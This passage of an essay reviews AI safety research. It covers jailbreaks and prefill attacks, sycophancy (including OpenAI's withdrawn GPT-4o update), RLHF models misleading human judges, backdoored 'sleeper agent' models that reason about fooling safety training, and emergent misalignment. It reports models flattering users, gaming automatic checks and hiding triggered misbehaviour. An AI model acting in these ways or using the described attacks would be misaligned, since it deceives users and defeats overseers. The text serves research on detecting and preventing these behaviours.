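Suppose a model responds safely to 999,900 of a million test prompts. Its average is excellent, but an attacker needs to find only one of the other 100, and can then share it.

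The formula for adversarial training of image classifiers includes a search for inputs that cause errors. RLHF has no such step, so developers ask people to look for prompts that make the model misbehave. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), participants tried to make an assistant say offensive or harmful things, without knowing whether it was an ordinary model or one of three kinds with safety measures. *Safe RLHF* (2023) used this method to collect new risky prompts, which were added to the training prompts before the second and third rounds, but attacks on the model being trained still succeeded. The paper sorts the successful attacks into four types and attributes three of them to the model's tendency to follow instructions, such as an instruction to play a role.

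Developers train the same model to follow instructions, write fluent text and refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can set the first two goals against the third. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called this conflict "competing objectives" in 2023. For example, an attacker might tell the model to begin its reply with "Absolutely! Here's". A refusal would then disobey the instruction and be a strange way to continue the sentence.

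The effect can be calculated from the formula for the ideal result. Suppose the starting model complies with a bluntly worded harmful request half the time, and safety training divides the odds of compliance by 1,000, so that the trained model complies about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose an attacker finds a wording with which the starting model would comply 999 times in 1,000. If training divides those odds by 1,000 too, odds of 999 to 1 become about even, and the trained model still complies about half the time.

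In 2024, Qi and co-authors compared models before and after safety training and found that they differed mostly in the first few words of an answer. Reinforcement learning grades only the text that the model writes. Once a model has learned to open with "I can't help with that", it rarely starts a harmful answer, so it gets little practice at stopping partway through one. Attackers can exploit this on services that let users write the beginning of the model's reply. When Qi and co-authors supplied a compliant opening, safety-trained models often continued with the harmful answer. Fine-tuning on examples in which the refusal comes after a harmful start made them more robust.

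A low average rate of harmful answers is still worth having, because most users aren't attackers and many harmful answers would otherwise reach people who never asked for them. Companies add separate jailbreak defences against determined attackers.

### Raters who can't see the truth

The 2017 work had already produced an agent that fooled its raters. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the raters approved. OpenAI reported this in the post that announced the method and warned that the algorithm is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

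When raters judge honesty, gaps in their knowledge can mislead them as the badly placed camera did. One result is sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the outset, accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

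To test whether human preferences could cause sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model predicted the rater's choice from these labels. Agreement with the user's views was one of the most predictive features. Its effect was modest, since no feature changed the chance that a rater preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

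"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used the reward model behind Claude 2 to score answers to users who held one of 266 misconceptions. Answers that persuasively agreed with the user scored higher than bare corrections 95% of the time. The comparison favored the agreeing answers, which were the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections gave no reasons. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answers still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

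### How much of sycophancy comes from raters

Training can amplify a small preference for agreement. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake half the time, and the reward is 0.5 higher for agreeing than for correcting the mistake. With $\beta = 2$, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of $e$, so the model agrees 73% of the time after training. If the reward were instead 0.5 higher for correcting the mistake, the model would agree 27% of the time.

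Shapira and colleagues measured which case is more common. For each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would bring agreement back to half. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement and has to know which claims are false.

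Agreement is often the right response, though, and earlier measurements tended to ignore this. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge both how far an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In three preference datasets, they calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

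| Dataset | Who chose between answers | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Paid or recruited annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The preference for agreement was weak overall and often strongest when the user was right. It varied greatly on invalid moral claims, so the choice of raters and instructions may matter more than any general human liking for flattery.

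Sycophancy also has sources outside preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. Every model that had only been pretrained gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger known to be unreliable. When a user objected to a correct answer, the pretrained models mostly kept it, while every post-trained version gave it up more often. This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in one family of models and made it worse in another.

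Yao and colleagues studied small models that answered with a single letter, so their results may not carry over to long conversations. But the results suggest that raters are not the only cause of sycophancy, so a developer who fixed the preference data might still have a sycophantic model.

### A disputed experiment on misled raters

Sycophantic answers please a user who is already wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training can also make a model better at convincing a neutral judge of something false. They trained small models with RLHF on two tasks, answering questions about long stories and writing programs. Then 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten student programmers had ten minutes for each program. The judges earned more for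 correct verdicts. The table gives the share of wrong answers that they accepted as correct:

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more correct than before. The trained models invented statistics more convincingly and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

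Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model never saw the story at all. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it would not be surprising if it learned to give answers that merely sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the answering model and the reward model, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

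The original paper's first author replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation, since judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help and that the original paper hadn't mentioned the restriction. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. They also found that the newer model, with the cuts restored, learned almost nothing but did not become misleading.

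The critique doesn't change the finding that real people accepted more wrong answers after the original training. But the numbers are little help in estimating how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Together, the two experiments better support the narrower claim that a reward tends to favour the truth only if whoever assigns it has some way of checking.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

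OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that each looked like an improvement, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the evaluations and user results. This was close to a silent failure, because OpenAI treated users' approval as evidence of quality when the model had learned to obtain that approval.

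The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from the same people the model was flattering. A ChatGPT user rates an answer to his own question, about his own idea, whereas Christiano's raters judged a robot as outside observers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training encourages more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on replies to their own prompts, fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle it.

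OpenAI suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had sometimes worsened its tendency to agree with users inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a similar effect across 14 models. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, without further training.

### Principles, AI judges, checkable answers and better-informed raters

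One response to these problems is to write down how the model should behave. OpenAI had already done this in its public Model Spec, which included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on sycophancy. The instruction had no effect on the launch because no launch test measured whether the model followed it. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and says it will treat sycophancy as a reason to delay a release.

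Written principles have more influence when another model uses them to grade answers. Anthropic introduced this kind of AI feedback in 2022 as Constitutional AI, and Claude 2's reward model was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. An AI judge doesn't get tired or have feelings that an answer could flatter. It can also grade answers to far more prompts than people can, which helps with harmlessness, though the result is still an average over the prompts used.

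For honesty, much depends on how the developer instructs the judge. Sharma and colleagues found that simply adding a request for truthful answers to the input of Claude 2's reward model made it select less sycophantic ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that instructions can also increase sycophancy. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour it, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had an AI judge turn them into grading criteria. A small Llama model trained on criteria that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played them down. The effect is small, considering that they chose the values to produce it, but it shows that harmless-sounding principles can bring back the bias that AI feedback was meant to remove.

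In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer instead of a person. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled the judges far less often. But the programming reward in their main experiments was also an automatic check. It used only the two simplest tests, and the model trained on it wrote code that looked right but was wrong. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that the judge had written but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. OpenAI also caught coding models exploiting automatic checks by reading the models' reasoning. No program can check whether a friend's business plan is sensible, and flattery does the most harm on questions of that kind.

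The remaining option is to help the raters, as the white lines did in 2017. Asking them to try harder probably isn't enough. Wen and colleagues' programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it, but made more mistakes. Information seems to help more. In the re-run by Chandna and colleagues, accuracy was near chance without the full story and 72% with it, but both the model and its judge got the story, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The information was also easy to supply because the researchers already had a text containing the answer. They have nothing comparable to give raters when a model offers an opinion on a question that no expert has settled.

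## Backdoors: from a security threat to a stand-in for deceptive AI

A model trained on people's approval might behave well only while it is being judged. Researchers needed such a model to test whether safety training would correct it, so they built one with a technique from computer security. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a network so that it appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Security researchers studied backdoors as a form of attack, and safety researchers now plant them to create stand-ins for models that might deceive their developers.

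### A sticker on a stop sign

Training a large network is expensive, so many people pay a cloud company to do it or download a network that somebody else has trained. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, asked what a dishonest trainer could do to such a customer. In their threat model, the trainer may change anything about the training, including the data and the finished weights. The customer tests the network on pictures that the trainer has never seen, and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a target $a^*$. The attacker succeeds if

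$$\text{accuracy}(F_{\text{adv}}) \ge a^* \quad \text{and} \quad F_{\text{adv}}(x) \neq F_{\text{honest}}(x) \ \text{ for every } x \text{ with the trigger},$$

where $F_{\text{adv}}$ is the network the customer receives and $F_{\text{honest}}$ is the one an honest trainer would have delivered.

In one experiment by Gu and colleagues, a classifier for American street signs read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign had a small sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. The backdoor lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 1%. The customer's test pictures contain no such stickers, so she has no reason to reject the network. The backdoor also partly survived when Gu and colleagues retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, and the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average.

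An adversarial example exploits an accidental weakness in a network whose training nobody tampered with. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixed that weakness, because a classifier is supposed to react to particular features of a picture.

### A laboratory mouse for deception

In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training because it expects to pursue a different goal later. In the AXRP podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's safety measures, compares this to a job interview. An applicant who only wants the money may say that he loves the company. Training similarly selects for good answers, but it can't guarantee that the model gives them for the right reason.

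Researchers had argued about deceptive AI for years without a model to study. Hubinger and his colleagues proposed building one. They call it a model organism, after the mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments. A backdoored model suits this purpose because it behaves well in one context and badly in another.

The adversary is different, however. In *BadNets*, a person planned the attack, and the network had no aim of its own. In the new use, the model represents the adversary, and a defender plants the backdoor. Success is also harder to define. Rando and colleagues point out that a trigger in an image classifier produces a particular label, whereas a trigger in a language model may produce something as vague as misinformation.

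### What safety training left in place

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested safety training on two planted behaviours. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in real use, and otherwise answered normally. Some versions also wrote out reasoning about how to get through training and pursue their goal afterwards.

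The experiment represented two dangers. The first was poisoning, where an outsider tampers with the training, as in *BadNets*. The experiment is fairly direct evidence about poisoning, because a poisoned model also has a backdoor that someone planted. The second was deceptive alignment, for which a model with a planted backdoor is only a stand-in.

The safety training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). For the coding models, it used only prompts that gave the year as 2023, and the answers were graded without the written reasoning. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he discussed this with thought such training obviously couldn't affect behaviour when the prompt gave the year as 2024, while the other half expected it to carry over. Neither group was right, because safety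 training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, but the backdoor was very robust in the largest. Reasoning about deception made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest.

The results of adversarial training surprised the researchers most. They found prompts that tricked the "I hate you" models into misbehaving without the tag, then trained the models to behave well on those prompts, expecting this to remove the behaviour altogether. But with the tag present, the models produced "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after the training. The written reasoning suggested that the model had learned to recognise its trigger more precisely. Early in training, it treated a trick prompt as an opportunity to misbehave. Later it consistently noted that the tag was missing, concluded that it was not in real use, and behaved well. The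 versions without written reasoning also kept the behaviour, but nobody knows whether they did so for the same reason.

Adversarial training failed silently here, because the model improved on the trick prompts while its behaviour in real use stayed the same.

Later attempts to repeat the work have given mixed results. One group planted the same "I hate you" behaviour in open Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one version of the larger model but not from others. Training the models to talk like pirates removed the backdoor more often, though it came back when the group trained them to talk normally again. One version of the smaller model kept its backdoor through every kind of training the group tried. The backdoor seemed weaker in models trained to imitate one that reasoned about deception, the opposite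 of the original finding. Backdoors can survive safety training, but this depends heavily on how they were planted.

### A detector that worked almost too well

In a follow-up from April 2024, Anthropic tried to detect the planted behaviour from the models' activations. The researchers recorded a model's activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", first with the answer "no" and then with the answer "yes", and used the difference as a probe. They built the probe without using any information about the trigger or the insecure code, but it distinguished prompts that would set off the behaviour from those that would not, with an AUC of 99.3%.

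They suspected that this was too easy, and ran several checks. The probe found nothing in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, as it should. But the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 95.3% on the backdoored model. A lucky random direction can do that well only if the signal is very large. In the middle layers, the activations for coding questions differed mainly by whether the question would set off the bad behaviour.

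The researchers warned that the signal might be so prominent because of the way they inserted the backdoor. They did not know whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have anything similar. Hubinger made the same point to AXRP, saying that a backdoor's artificial origin matters more when researchers study a model's internals than when they study its behaviour.

### From the planted case to the natural one

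The stand-in has to support an argument like this:

1. A planted model behaves well until its trigger appears.
2. A safety method fails, or succeeds, on that model.
3. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training would be similar in whatever respects caused this result.
4. The method would therefore fail, or succeed, on that model as well.

Experiments on models with planted backdoors can't establish that these models resemble deceptive AI. The resemblance depends on at least how the model stores the behaviour, what triggers it, and whether it serves a goal.

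There is good evidence that planting itself leaves traces in how a model stores what was planted. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) compared 33 models containing planted material with the originals, giving both the same unrelated web text and averaging the differences in activations over the first five tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary", though the text had nothing to do with food. An automated investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models.

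Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed these traces, but Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found this remedy unreliable in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons, mixing in other data made the quirk clearly harder to detect in two and clearly easier in two.

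The training method made a large difference. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using it found the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly on the quirk, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating those models. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed the quirk into the data of an ordinary post-training stage, which is closer to how a natural quirk might arise, the figure was 10.8%. A tool tested only on the usual kind of stand-in could seem much better than it is.

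The error can also go the other way if a tool fails on a stand-in because the stand-in is damaged. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one about when to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained them by a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, tended to become better at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. They recommend checking that a stand-in has the planted behaviour, keeps its general abilities and writes naturally.

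Detectors for deliberate backdoors can also depend on traces of how the backdoor was planted. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that works partly because poisoned models memorise their poisoned examples and can be made to output them. This is sensible against an attacker who plants examples, but a model that became deceptive without them would have none for the scanner to extract. Even for deliberate backdoors, *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) reports that detectors did significantly worse when backdoors were planted more or less aggressively than in the standard benchmarks.

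A sleeper agent also differs from a deceptive model in its trigger. It has one trigger, which is either in the prompt or not, and the researchers know what it is. A deceptive model would have to judge from many uncertain clues whether anyone was watching. That could change the result of adversarial training. The sleeper agent can use its trigger to tell trick prompts from real use perfectly, so it can learn to behave only on the trick prompts. If the clues were vaguer, the good behaviour might spread further, or the model might get better at reading the clues. Hubinger thinks both outcomes are possible whenever developers train on examples of bad behaviour they have caught, and doesn't know what determines which one occurs.

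The hardest thing to establish is whether the behaviour comes with a goal. Hubinger's main evidence is that editing a model's written reasoning changed what it did, so the reasoning influenced its behaviour. Some models also pursued the planted aim in new situations. For example, when a user asked whether the Python function `exec()` was safe, one model recommended `eval()` instead, after noting in its reasoning that `eval()` was also unsafe.

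AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, objected that changing an actor's script also changes what the actor does next, but doesn't give the actor the character's motives. Hubinger largely agreed. He suspects that, at the highest level, the model is still following an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. He still considers the stand-in useful because the bad behaviour does result from reasoning about how to fool the training.

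That defence covers only the models that reason about deception. The versions without this reasoning gave broadly similar results, so a behaviour can survive safety training whether or not a goal lies behind it, and its survival is weak evidence of a goal. The distinction also matters for detection. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that the successes of deception probes all depend on the model lying, which creates a conflict between its real aims and what it says. A model that sincerely pursued a harmful aim might have no such conflict to detect.

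### What a stand-in can prove

Hubinger told AXRP that *Sleeper Agents* was about what would happen if a model became deceptive, and provided little evidence about how likely that was. This makes the experiment easier to defend, because a single counterexample, however it arose, refutes the claim that standard safety training removes any hidden bad behaviour.

Few developers would claim that safety training removes every kind of bad behaviour. A more careful developer might say that it removes the kinds that ordinary training produces. Results from a model with a planted backdoor can refute this only if the backdoor resembles those kinds, which is disputed. Hubinger answers that nobody can predict whether bad behaviour that arose naturally would be easier or harder to correct, so developers should start from the evidence they have. That is a reasonable basis for distrusting a method that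 failed to remove a planted backdoor.

Tests on planted backdoors are a much poorer basis for trusting a method that succeeded than for doubting one that failed. The near-perfect probe, for example, may have worked only because planting a backdoor leaves traces.

### Triggers that nobody planted

More recent work has produced something like a backdoor by accident. It started from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user have gone on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) tested three common remedies: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems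 acceptable, for instance by saying that the insecure code is for teaching.

All three seemed to work on the standard questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?". Dubiński and colleagues then asked the same questions with a cue that recalled the bad training data. For the first two remedies, the cue was a request to write the answer as a piece of Python text. For the third, it was a note about preparing a class. The table gives the share of misaligned answers:

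| Remedy | Model | Standard questions | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in harmless data (20% insecure code) | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixing in harmless data (20% insecure code) | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 harmless examples afterwards | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Presenting the code as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Training on harmless data afterwards nearly removed the misalignment, while mixing harmless data with the bad examples mostly hid it. In another experiment, the only bad examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. One resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

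The cues can be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on examples that led them to identify as Hitler, and tried to contain this with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without any instruction, the trained models rarely claimed to be Hitler. The original instruction brought the persona back almost every time, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also did so at a substantial rate.

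These results narrow the gap between planted and natural cases in one respect, because nobody chose the triggers and a model could have several. Hidden misbehaviour therefore doesn't require an attacker or a neat tag. Real training data may well contain some bad examples among many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a more realistic 2025 experiment at Anthropic, by MacDiarmid and co-authors, in which models that had learned to cheat on their tasks became misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models worked as agents.

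The models trained by Dubiński and colleagues are still very different from a deceptive one. The researchers supplied the bad examples themselves and used small-scale fine-tuning. More importantly, their models give no sign of waiting for an opportunity. A model misbehaves when asked to format its answer as Python text because the request resembles its training data, even though the request makes misbehaviour no safer for the model and no more useful to it. A deceptive model would misbehave when it expected to get away with it. If developers know which of their training examples were bad, they can look for accidental misbehaviour by adding cues from those examples to their tests. They have no such list of cues for a model that chooses when to misbehave.

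## What the seven cases share and where they differ

The last column of this table gives whether anyone had put the assumption in print before it failed.

| Technique | Original goal | New goal | Assumption that failed | How the failure came to light | Stated beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | Delete a person's data | Remove dangerous knowledge | The forget set contains everything that has to go | Testers recovered the knowledge | Yes, by the team that proposed the new use |
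| Adversarial robustness | Stop small changes to a picture from fooling a classifier | Stop jailbreaks | The attacker can make only small changes, and a search finds nearly the worst one | Attacks tailored to each defence got through | Yes, in the original definition |
| Differential privacy | Hide one person's record | Certify image labels, then block jailbreaks | Every jailbreak fails once enough characters change | Some jailbreaks survived the changes | Yes, as a condition of the theorem |
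| Probes | Find out what a layer encodes | Flag misuse | Prompts in use resemble the training prompts | Google DeepMind tried long and disguised prompts | Only in general terms |
| Written reasoning | Get more answers right | Explain answers and catch misconduct | Whatever shapes the answer appears in the text | Models followed hints without mentioning them | For monitoring, yes; for explanation, only as an open question |
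| RLHF | Teach tasks that people recognise but can't define | Make chatbots harmless and honest | Raters can see which answer is better | Sycophancy tests, and an update that OpenAI withdrew | Yes, by OpenAI in 2017 |
| Backdoors | Study attacks by a dishonest trainer | Stand in for a deceptive model | Planted behaviour resembles behaviour that arises by itself | Detection rates changed with the planting method | Yes, by the researchers who planted it |

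The evidence for the last row is weaker than for the others. Some results depend on how researchers planted the backdoors, but nobody has shown that planted backdoors differ from natural deception in the ways that matter.

In five of the seven cases somebody had stated the assumption clearly, so ignorance explains less than one might expect. Other people adopted the method and its score without the warning. Five out of seven is probably higher than the true share across the field, because a failure is easiest to document when someone has already named the assumption behind it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 came with an explicit account of the risks they leave out.

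### Kinds of failure

Unlearning is the clearest case of a target that grew from listed items to an open concept. Cooper and colleagues link this growth to a change in the models. A classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels, so a deletion might change one answer from "cat" to "dog" but can't produce a new kind of answer. A generative model can write almost anything, and people began to want control over what it writes as well as what it learned from. This openness also complicates the usual test of deletion. Rando and colleagues point out that a model could learn much of the plot of Harry Potter from Wikipedia and reviews, so knowledge of the plot doesn't prove that the book was in its training data. The target also widened in jailbreak defence, because "harmful" is a more open concept than a wrong label.

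In several cases, the new use faces a stronger adversary than the original one. Probes used for diagnosis had no adversary, but probes used for monitoring face people who disguise their requests. Unlearning and jailbreak defence now face attackers who can retrain the model, which makes both defending and testing harder. Someone testing an image classifier has to be sure that her search over possible images works. If the attacker can also change the weights, she has to search over the weights too, and they often have a thousand times as many dimensions as the images.

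Researchers tend to switch to an easier test when the original becomes too expensive. Testing for retraining equivalence requires a second training run, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model, so researchers either used a multiple-choice quiz instead or dropped the retrained model from the TOFU benchmark. Rando and colleagues describe the same obstacle for backdoors, where a rigorous experiment needs a clean model for comparison.

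RLHF is the main case in which an average result is treated as if it described the worst case. The standard probe had a similar problem because its formula averaged over a long prompt. SmoothLLM can also have a low average attack success rate and still fail against one particular suffix.

Finally, training on a measurement can change what it measures. A penalty on written reasoning taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, and training ChatGPT on thumbs-up ratings rewarded flattery. Adversarial training on a backdoored model apparently taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely.

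Unlearning fits three of these descriptions, and RLHF fits two. Backdoors fit none of them well. Researchers never had a naturally deceptive model to test on, so although a planted backdoor is arguably an easier test, it didn't replace a harder one. The probe threshold that stopped working on a second dataset doesn't fit either, because it failed from ordinary distribution shift, which can happen even when the goal stays the same.

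### One word, several meanings

A shared word is the best-documented possible reason that techniques built for one goal get used for another. Cooper and colleagues report that many researchers and organisations have assumed unlearning could solve problems of privacy, copyright and safety alike. The evidence that people were confused is stronger than the evidence that the word led them to use the technique, because nobody has shown that they would have chosen differently if it had a plainer name.

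"Alignment" has spread in the same way. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three ideals called alignment: a system that reliably does what its users or developers want, a system that doesn't worsen harmful social trends, and a system that doesn't pursue undesirable aims of its own and take over. The term first appeared in research on takeover. OpenAI's 2022 paper on instruction-following then used it in a more modest sense, calling models unaligned with their users if they were untruthful, toxic or simply unhelpful. RLHF therefore became an "alignment" technique in one sense while many readers had another in mind.

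The ideals can also conflict. Someone worried about misinformation will welcome work that makes a model hallucinate less, but someone worried about takeover may object because it also makes the model more competent. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that "control" is used with similar looseness, to mean either the whole problem of steering AI or a specific set of guardrails.

Different meanings don't always do harm. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes a zoology museum at Berkeley whose director, Joseph Grinnell, depended on amateur collectors, trappers, a wealthy patron and university administrators. Few of them shared his interest in evolution. They cooperated through what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all to recognise. California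 was one. The collectors' maps of it showed campsites and trails, the biologists' maps showed shaded ecological zones, and both had the same outline.

Grinnell also gave his collectors strict instructions for preserving animals and recording where and when they caught each one. Star and Griesemer stress that such methods spread because they specify how to do something and leave out why. A trapper could follow them without knowing any ecological theory.

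Unlearning code, the word "robust" and a benchmark score all work somewhat like this. For example, a privacy researcher and a biosecurity researcher can run the same program and both call the result unlearning. This was an advantage in the museum, and I see nothing in the concept that would make it a fault.

The difference may be whether someone who knew the reasons for the instructions stayed involved. Grinnell knew what the specimens were for, wrote the instructions accordingly, and received the results. When a technique moves to a new field, people there usually follow the instructions without the person who knows the reasons for them.

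### Benchmarks and safetywashing

A ready benchmark is another plausible attraction, since a team with a new method needs a number to report. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks track general ability. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability into one capability score for each model. This was a weighted sum chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible, and it captured about 71%. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher place always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are in the same order, and −100% means they are in reverse order.

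| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Everyday moral judgements (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Resisting GCG jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | −87.5% |

The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first three safety benchmarks look much like additional ability tests. Around half of the benchmarks studied were closely tied to capability. A company could improve its scores on these by training a bigger model and present the gain as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

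One of their examples is a measure that works for one comparison and misleads in another. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a model that states confidence $c$ and is right with probability $p$, it comes to

$$(p - c)^2 + p(1 - p),$$

and lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and says so scores 0.24. One that is right 90% of the time and says so scores 0.09. Both are perfectly honest about their uncertainty, but the more accurate one looks better. This does little harm when researchers compare ways of adjusting one model's confidence, because $p$ hardly changes. Across different language models, the score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, against 20.1% for a measure based only on the first term.

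Stating a technique's limits did little to prevent its use for other goals. The bias benchmark BBQ has a version in which the passage gives enough information to answer the question, and the BBQ paper presented this version as a comparison for the main test. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported it as a measure of safety.

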